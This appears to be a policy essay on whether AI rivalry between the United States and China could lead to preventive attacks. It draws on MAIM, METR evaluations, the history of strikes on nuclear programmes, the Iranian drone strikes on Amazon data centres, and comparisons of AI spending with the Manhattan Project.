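False beliefs also drove the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were still making the weapons in secret. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991. Belief in a hidden enemy weapon had discouraged Germany from using nerve agents, but it encouraged Soviet scientists to build more weapons. If the Chinese government wrongly believed that the United States had a secret AI project, it might likewise become more careful about attacking while spending more on its own project.

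### What outsiders can see of AI

A large AI project leaves more physical evidence than a biological laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that only a few companies make the most advanced chips and that large data centres require a lot of construction and power.

| Visible sign | What it can tell an outsider | What it does not settle |
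|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Where they are and roughly how big | Who is using them |
| Chip production and sales | The most computing power a country could have | How many chips buyers have smuggled or rent abroad |
| Power use | Whether a site is busy | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Public models | What the released version can do | What the company keeps for itself |

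None of this reveals the algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets out of its chips. It also does not reveal unreleased models, or when AI systems begin to improve themselves without human help. Outsiders know that Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026 only because Anthropic published the figure, and they cannot independently check it. A government laboratory would have even less reason to publish such a number.

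DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, shows that the visible signs of capability can mislead. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models, although DeepSeek had far fewer chips than the leading American companies. In AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. Their surprise suggests that intelligence agencies had not given adequate warning.

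But DeepSeek had publicly released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and a long technical paper on the underlying model in December. As with the calcium in 1949, the evidence existed before the people who needed it took it seriously. Many observers then overreacted. The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the underlying model and left out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of chips.

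R1 was also easy to assess after its release because anyone could download it. Arnold notes that Chinese companies tend to publish their models, so American analysts can examine them more closely than Chinese analysts can examine closed American models. He thinks China may still find it easier overall to assess its rival, because security at American companies is poor and Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate.

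### Tests that can no longer measure the best models

Even people with access to a model may not know how capable it is. METR, an American research organisation, gives models tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. In May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer lengths. In June METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely, and METR did not consider them robust.

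A test can locate a model's limit only if it has enough tasks the model fails. If a test has only five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completes three, the model's true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Longer tasks would help, but they take weeks of skilled work to design and check, and new models arrive every few months.

A rival government usually knows less than METR does. It can buy access to a public model, but the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so testing it would not show what the full version can do. Even if a model scored well on a benchmark, the rival would have to guess how much it would help an army shoot down drones or disable networks. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are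 right.

### Arnold's objection to MAIM

Under MAIM, states sabotage a rival's project when it gets too close to superintelligence, so they have to know how close it is. Arnold thinks they will often get this wrong, for four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, because new algorithms or better ways of learning from data can matter as much.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
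- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are too much for an intelligence agency to watch closely.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, since the victim can't tell whether a spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its models.

He says American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence and order an attack. Or they might miss a new model design and never respond. MAIM also gives a leading state that fears sabotage a reason to pretend it is further behind, whereas a state that wants its AI lead to frighten rivals has a reason to exaggerate it.

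The first error could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose spies catch nine out of ten real cases and raise a false alarm in one out of ten other years. An alarm would be correct only 32 per cent of the time (0.045 ÷ 0.14). The United States could tolerate 111 false alerts from its detection system because checking one took little more than another flight. In Arnold's scenario, a government that waits to check may lose its last chance to act. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to strike first.

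Hendrycks and Khoja tell Arnold what they tell their other critics, that the race itself causes these dangers. They also expect governments to watch each other's AI projects whether or not anyone accepts MAIM, because spying on rivals' technology is part of an intelligence agency's job. They think states are unlikely to rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide. Hendrycks and Khoja would also take a state's refusal to be transparent as a sign of hostile intent.

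But at first, governments would have to rely on threats of sabotage while observation was still poor. A company's refusal to admit inspectors is also weaker evidence than it looks, since companies have ordinary reasons to protect their trade secrets. And if AI companies improve their security to keep out criminals, foreign governments will see less as well.

### A long wait or a fast race

In her chapter of the collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty makes the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, because states know that something important is coming but cannot judge how far along their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore prefers fast development, as long as governments can observe its progress. AGI might then reduce misunderstandings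 further by simulating how each side would react in a crisis.

Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. He says companies in a hurry cut corners, and notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. Governments under the same pressure might connect AI to their armed forces before they understand it. He also points out that the ideas and arrangements that stabilised the Cold War took a long time to develop, while the balance in AI could change within weeks.

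They disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps puts AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expects that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, there will be no long period of ambiguity to shorten.

The benefit of speed also depends on how it changes the annual risk of war. If that risk were 2 per cent, the chance of war would be about 33 per cent over 20 years of uncertainty and about 10 per cent over five. But if racing raised the annual risk to 8 per cent, five years would be about as dangerous as 20 years at 2 per cent. Kreps assumes that governments could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that does not, and this is a greater worry in a close race. Her case for transparency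 is therefore stronger than her case for speed.

### What verification could change

Inspections could make alarms more trustworthy. In the example above, if inspections cut false alarms from one ordinary year in ten to one in a hundred, an alarm would be correct about 83 per cent of the time. Inspections could also make restraint easier, since a government threatened over a dangerous project could comply by stopping it and proving that it had.

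Brundage suggests starting with modest steps, such as advance notice of major new models and visits to each other's laboratories. Later, special hardware might confirm that a model had not changed, or that its owner was keeping certain promises, without exposing the model. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Knowing where every chip is would still not show what it is doing, and verifying that, the hardest part, is still a research problem.

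Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, are less hopeful about inspecting AI itself. Military and civilian AI are often the same software, so inspectors would need to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. Such standards would help a government count a rival's military AI, but the rival could still pursue superintelligence secretly in an apparently civilian laboratory.

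The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold talks by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the agenda is the technology's risks and benefits. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

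Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, if the other side reports the accident promptly and is believed. Shared testing methods could help the two governments describe a model's capabilities in the same terms. But neither measure would let one country check what the other is building. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

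## Whether states attack a rival's programme

MAIM works only if states are willing to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Warnings that an AI race will lead to war often assume the same willingness. Since the Second World War, governments have often considered attacking foreign nuclear programmes but have done so less often, mostly against countries that could not hit back hard. The United States and China could both hit back with nuclear weapons.

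### When a preventive attack looks worthwhile

A government considering a preventive attack compares the harm it expects if it waits with the harm it would suffer for attacking. Let D be the harm it fears from the rival's new weapon, q the chance of suffering that harm if nobody interferes, and s the chance that an attack prevents it. As before, r is the chance of retaliation and C is the harm retaliation would do. Attacking looks better than waiting when

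sqD − rC > 0.

In this example q is always 0.3.

| Situation | s | D | r | C | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rival with a single site | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 18 − 10 = 8 |
| The same rival a year later, with many sites | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 20 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Nuclear-armed rival with a single site | 0.6 | 100 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 18 − 50 = −32 |
| The same nuclear-armed rival, if the attacker fears ten times as much harm | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 180 − 50 = 130 |

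The weak rival is worth attacking now but not in a year, so a government that expects to lose this chance has a reason to act quickly. A nuclear arsenal deters the attack even if the chance of retaliation is only 5 per cent. But the same arsenal no longer deters an attacker that believes the rival's project threatens its own survival. People who fear an attack on an AI project are mostly worried about this last case.

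The formula also assumes that the effects of a successful attack are permanent. If the weak rival rebuilt, so that the attack removed only a tenth of the expected harm, the value of the attack would fall from 8 to 1.8 − 10 = −8.2. How long past attacks delayed their targets therefore matters a great deal.

### Why the United States let its rivals build the bomb

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that American officials took preventive war against the Soviet Union more seriously than people later remembered. Between 1949 and 1954 they expected their nuclear lead to shrink, and some wanted to attack before it did. The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, after he told a reporter in September 1950 that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

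NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a large American military build-up, rejected preventive war. Like the Harmon committee, it argued that an atomic attack would probably neither force a Soviet surrender nor save Western Europe. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. President Eisenhower wondered in a 1953 memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but his administration had formally ruled out preventive war by early 1955. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs as well as its army.

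China was much weaker. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and his officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs or even using tactical nuclear weapons against the programme, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change too little to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. That September President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather see China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China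 tested one a month later.

American intelligence was also poor. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium enriched at a plant they thought was not yet ready. An attack aimed at the plutonium would have missed the uranium used in the bomb.

The Soviet Union considered its own attack on China in 1969, after the two countries fought on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. This case is a closer parallel to AI rivals, because China already had nuclear weapons, though it had few ways to deliver them to Soviet cities. The Soviet Union did not attack. That autumn, China agreed to border talks it had been avoiding. Some historians think the Soviet threats compelled China to talk, but China kept its nuclear programme.

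Hendrycks and colleagues use the Chinese case and the philosopher Bertrand Russell's call for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to argue that fear of a rival's rise can tempt leaders into attacking. Both examples support that claim, but the United States attacked neither country, so they are weak evidence for MAIM's forecast that states would carry out the sabotage.

### The raids on Iraq and Syria

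Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. France had supplied the reactor, and international inspectors monitored it. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate at the time. In 1991 it fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona, but Fuhrmann says the missiles did not come close.

Historians disagree about whether Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq never got a replacement reactor, because France refused to provide one. But a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center argues that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to develop expertise rather than to make plutonium for weapons, and that the raid triggered a much more determined effort to build a bomb by another route. According to the study, that effort was close to producing a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

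In the Gulf War, American aircraft badly damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants, but many bombs missed and the Americans did not know about some of the sites. United Nations inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest after the war. The inspections achieved more than the bombing, but Iraq accepted them only because it had lost.

The raid on Syria in September 2007 looks more successful. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor at al-Kibar, which North Korea was helping to build. Bush thought a strike would be militarily easy but refused because he expected attacking without warning or a public justification to cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor and kept quiet about it for more than a decade. Syria had missiles and chemical weapons but did not retaliate, which Israel's silence made easier. It bulldozed the site and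 never rebuilt the reactor. Global Security Review nevertheless calls the success limited, since it is unclear how close Syria was to a bomb, or whether it was trying to build one.

Israel attacked both countries before either reactor could produce much plutonium. Each programme also depended on one main site. Fuhrmann lists six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to do comparable damage. If the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each facility, it would have only about a 53 per cent chance of destroying all six.

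### Iran, from sabotage to war

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was the first known large attack on Iran's enrichment programme. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

American officials claimed that this and related sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found little sign of such a delay. Iran soon replaced the machines, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and on Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. So Iran could retaliate, but not on a scale that made the sabotage look reckless.

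On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and killing its scientists and commanders. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to L'Orient Today's *Nuclear sites in the Middle East targeted in the past*. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after warning that it would. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

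A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argued that the first Israeli attacks had set Iran back only slightly, probably not for long, and had given it more reason to build a bomb. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, was more favourable to the American strikes, arguing that they had set the programme back, appeared to stabilise the conflict and might discourage other countries from seeking nuclear weapons.

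The stability lasted less than a year. By early March 2026 the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader (AFP, *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war*, 2026). The case shows that states will attack a large, well-protected programme, but it does not suggest that one round of attacks is enough, even against a country with no nuclear weapons.

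### What predicted an attack

Well-known raids are a poor guide to how states usually behave, because restraint attracts less attention. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, therefore built a dataset that also includes attacks states seriously considered but did not carry out. It covers 1941 to 2000 and is limited to targets without nuclear weapons. Three factors made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely:

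- the two states had fought each other before
- the state developing nuclear technology was highly autocratic
- the two states had very different foreign policy interests.

Neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, part of a database of attempts to repeat published research, records that other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same result for past conflict. The estimate was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The rerun checked the calculations but not the choice of cases.

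Fuhrmann and Kreps counted 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they counted two peacetime strikes since 1941, the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in April and October 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear sites in June 2025. The forecast about Iran eventually proved wrong, but the attack came after direct fighting, which fits their theory that states are more likely to strike the nuclear facilities of countries they have fought.

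Quieter methods are much more common. A second article in Lawfare counts 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Assassination was the most frequent method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. Research described by Georgia Tech finds that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. By analogy, states could target AI researchers even where an airstrike would be too dangerous.

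The finding that retaliation does not deter attackers applies poorly to AI. None of the targets in the dataset had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them. The dataset also groups attacks that states carried out with attacks they only considered. Fear of retaliation may stop officials from ordering an attack even if it does little to stop them from discussing one. Fuhrmann's own account of the Chinese and North Korean cases supports this, since he says the United States refrained from attacking either country partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe.

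The other factors apply more clearly to a US attack on China than to a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought in Korea and their interests differ, but only China is autocratic. None of the strikes Fuhrmann examined on states without nuclear weapons hit a democracy. But the United States and Israel carried out many of those strikes, so the pattern may reflect who their rivals were more than it predicts how China would choose a target.

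### Data centres as targets

An AI project's buildings would be easier to hit than Iran's deepest enrichment plant, but a government might gain less by destroying them.

| | Enrichment plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Iran kept a plant near Qom secret until 2009 | A large site is hard to hide |
| Protection | That plant, Fordow, is deep inside a mountain | Most are ordinary buildings with guards and fences |
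| Spare capacity | A country may have only one or two plants | Other data centres can take over some of the work |
| What may survive | Expertise and hidden enriched uranium | Expertise and copies of trained models |
| Hardest part to replace | Centrifuges | Advanced chips and power equipment |

If a company backed up its training progress to another site every day, losing a data centre would erase at most a day of that progress. The company would also lose the chips, which might take months or years to replace. An attack would therefore do more damage to a country short of advanced chips than to one that could shift the work elsewhere. This currently makes China more vulnerable than the United States to the loss of a single large site.

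The first real evidence came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). The strikes disabled two of the three zones that make up Amazon's Emirati operations.

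According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. But the disruption was local, and Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. An expert quoted by AP said Amazon could easily manage without one data centre but might run out of capacity if it lost several in the same zone.

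Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes another reported strike around early April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta among their targets. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but this was unconfirmed. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September. So a cheap weapon can close a data centre for months, even if its owner can still serve most customers from elsewhere.

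Iran said it attacked Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain because they did work for the American military. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that analysts connected the strikes to AI's growing strategic role, but Iran was attacking an army's computing during a war, not trying to prevent research towards superintelligence.

The American nuclear arsenal did not protect the data centres either. The United States was already bombing Iran and had helped kill its leader, so Iran had little reason to expect better treatment if it held back. The data centres were also in other countries, and attacking them was less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than attacking Virginia or Texas. Companies that build AI data centres in the Gulf for its cheap energy may be putting them where American deterrence is weakest.

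### Three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the ways of preventing an attack on an AI project into denial, punishment and reassurance. He does not assume that China wants to attack, since it might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and adopt them faster. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to use. Mueller also notes that a state with AGI might attack its rivals to preserve its monopoly, a danger that RAND's Burdette and Demelash examine in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

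Denial lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds, through measures such as air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and spare capacity. A state has to pay for these measures before it knows whether anyone will attack, and they may slow its own research. They may also be useless if one weak point remains, such as a power line that serves several data centres. Mueller adds that denial works poorly against cheap attacks, which include drone strikes and hacking.

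Punishment raises C, the harm from retaliation. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals may do much to discourage large attacks. Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take too many strikes for the attacker to pass them off as a minor incident. Quiet sabotage is harder to deter, for the same reasons that most cyberattacks are. Retaliating against the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race could be happy to sacrifice its weaker industry to destroy a stronger one.

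Reassurance lowers q and D by making the rival less afraid of what will happen if it waits. The two governments could share some technology, let foreign observers see more of their work or agree on how to use it. A state could also leave its AI projects exposed to attack, as proposed under MAIM, but Mueller doubts that the United States could easily do this. Its AI industry is large, has much duplicate capacity and belongs to several companies that might not want to be left exposed.

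Some of these measures conflict. Burying a data centre, for example, strengthens denial but weakens reassurance. Weapons for punishing an attacker can also be used to attack first. Mueller therefore favours measures that serve one purpose without undermining the others, such as better ways to identify saboteurs. Spare capacity usually meets this standard too, though companies may object to the cost.

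In July 2025 Mueller and three RAND colleagues listed six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that it probably would not. Their conclusion seems right for open attacks on nuclear powers, because governments have rarely risked them. It is less reassuring about sabotage, which states have used much more freely and which could escalate if the victim discovered it.

Mueller's least demanding recommendation is that a country leading the race should not exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Such claims can raise the rival's estimate of D in the formula without giving the leader any new means of defending itself. But he points out that the American government has limited influence over what people believe about AGI. Companies and investors have much more, and they can attract money by promising that the technology will change everything.

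## Who pays for AI, who controls it and whether it obeys

Companies and investors provide most of the money for American AI. Taxpayers paid for the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the resulting bombs. Comparing the two therefore means comparing a weapons programme with an industry whose products are mostly for sale. A government may still be able to deter rivals with technology it does not own, but only if it can get access to that technology and rely on it to act when ordered and not before.

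### What the money buys

Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, reported for the Congressional Research Service that the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion and Apollo $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Implicit price deflator for gross domestic purchases*, an index of the prices Americans pay for what they buy, rose from 89.8 in 2008 (as recorded by the data site DBnomics) to 127.2 in 2025, a factor of 1.416. In 2025 dollars, the Manhattan Project therefore cost about $31 billion and Apollo about $139 billion.

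For AI, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. The midpoint, $730 billion, is about 2.2 per cent of American GDP, which is roughly $33 trillion. GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent before adjusting for inflation in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but an error of $1 trillion either way in the GDP estimate would change the share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

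| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $31 billion (2025 dollars) | About $139 billion (2025 dollars) | About $730 billion in 2026 alone |
| Peak share of US GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | About 2.2% |
| Duration | 5 fiscal years, 1942–46 | 14 fiscal years, 1960–73 | Continuing, with no planned end |
| Payer | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Four companies, their investors and lenders |
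| Owner | US government | US government | The companies |
| Goal | Build an atomic bomb | Land Americans on the Moon and bring them home | Sell computing and AI services, and improve the companies' own products |

At this rate the four companies spend the cost of a Manhattan Project about every 16 days. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* gives a figure of 19 days, because it uses lower spending estimates from earlier in the year and puts the bomb's cost at $36 billion. The gap is much smaller relative to the size of the economy, since AI spending's share of GDP is between five and six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

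The AI figure is approximate. It includes spending abroad and some spending that has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and much of the rest went on warehouses and the like. The figure also leaves out other big spenders, such as SpaceX, which runs the Colossus AI data centres.

The companies can't keep this up without their investors' support. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70 per cent in a year to about $62 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13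 per cent in a day after its latest results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. The Manhattan Project had no investors to satisfy. Stine writes that in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave it a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it.

Stine's report also covers federal energy research, a third case that people who cite the Manhattan Project seldom mention. Between 1974 and 2008 the government spent $118 billion on it in 2008 dollars, more than it had spent on Apollo, but most observers consider the results less impressive. Stine points out that the bomb and the Moon landing each had a single goal and the government as the customer, whereas energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to appeal to private buyers.

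Unlike the energy programmes, AI companies have no trouble finding private customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Google. Spending deters a rival only if it makes an attack look worse to that rival, and a data centre used to write software for banks does not do that. Nobody has published how much of the $730 billion pays for work that armed forces could use against a rival, but 1 per cent would be $7.3 billion, about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost.

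The best objection is that a government can convert commercial capacity to military use. Detroit's car factories made tanks and bombers after 1941, and a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in a rival state's. A data centre should also be much quicker to convert than a car factory, so commercial AI adds a lot to American latent power. But Japan knew how much American industry could produce and attacked anyway, so latent power may help more in winning a war than in preventing one.

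### Between full ownership and a free market

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, brought together more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that several of them said invoking the Manhattan Project hides the most important fact about AI today, which is that the government is not its main builder. An opinion article in Mint goes further and calls the Manhattan Project and today's AI development polar opposites.

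That is too strong, because private companies did much of the work on the bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Gross and Sampat (2022) add that policymakers who want to repeat the wartime effort tend to forget the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which managed dozens of programmes besides atomic fission. The office worked mainly through contracts with universities and companies. So states have long been able to steer a technology without owning the organisations that develop it.

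One way is to be the first big customer. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, or chip, in 1958 and 1959 without a government order. Early chips were too expensive for most commercial uses, but the Air Force wanted a smaller and more capable guidance computer for its Minuteman II missile and chose chips for it in 1962. NASA chose them for Apollo's guidance computer. Chris Miller writes in *Chip War* (2022) that Minuteman took a fifth of all the chips sold in 1965. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) shows what happened to the market:

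| Year | American chip sales | Average price | Government share | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% | $57 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million |

The last column multiplies sales by the government's share. Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold in six years, but by the end private buyers took most of the output. Military and space orders paid for the years in which manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply, though commercial demand would probably have come anyway once chips were cheap. The Air Force did not need to own the chip makers because it owned the missiles. Those missiles were part of the force that could survive an attack and retaliate, so in this case private technology contributed to a deterrent.

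DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, as Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA wanted to create machine intelligence, partly in response to a Japanese programme to build a new generation of computers. To win military support, it promised the Army a vehicle that drove itself across country, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage a battle at sea.

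The vehicle followed a road at walking pace in 1985 and went faster in later tests, but shadows and changes in the light could confuse it, and DARPA gave up on developing it into an Army scout. The pilot's assistant worked in simulations but never went into service as a complete system. Research on parallel computers and speech recognition did better. DARPA also paid for DART, a planning program that helped schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. DARPA itself later claimed that DART alone had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI. Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative never achieved its goal of machine intelligence because its parts were never integrated into working systems.

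The Air Force knew what it wanted from a chip and manufacturers could already make one, whereas DARPA was paying for something nobody knew how to build. Levin and Maas think the United States would have been in the same position with a bomb project in 1932. DARPA's initiative was also small by present standards, costing a little over $2 billion in 2025 dollars, roughly what the four big technology companies now spend in a day. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what larger sums can do with today's methods, but it shows that a military programme with clear aims and steady funding can still fail to produce a weapon.

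Much of the US government's direct support for AI in recent years has gone to chip manufacturing. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and in August 2025 the government agreed to buy about a tenth of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel as grants. The Pentagon has acted more like a customer, signing contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government also has a research programme, the Genesis Mission. The state was the main buyer of chips in 1962, but these measures do not make it the main buyer of AI. If all four Pentagon contracts paid out in full in a single year, they would come to $800 million, or about 0.11 per cent of the 2026 capital spending.

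China relies more on state investment funds. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. City governments also subsidise computing for start-ups. But Chinese AI is not a state project either, and companies such as DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, are private. Beijing can still influence private companies. State-linked investors hold 1 per cent stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. The Chinese government may therefore have more control over its AI companies than Washington has over larger American ones.

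### Who can threaten and who can hold back

A threat deters only if the government making it can carry it out, and can hold back when the rival complies. The American president can do both with nuclear weapons. With AI, a company might refuse to let the government use its model for an attack, or might do something the government had promised would not happen.

In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove terms that restricted the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance, as the Department of Defense wanted. The department set a deadline in late February. Anthropic still refused and lost the contract, and the department designated it a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. War on the Rocks reported in September that courts had found the designation unlawful.

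A rival could easily read too much into this dispute. Anthropic objected to particular uses of its models, which it had been selling to the armed forces until then. The Pentagon also has other suppliers, and Cyber Command and the NSA have been putting several leading models on their most secret systems. The dispute shows that one company can refuse the government in peacetime, but it is weaker evidence about wartime, when the government would have stronger legal powers and companies would be under far more pressure to help.

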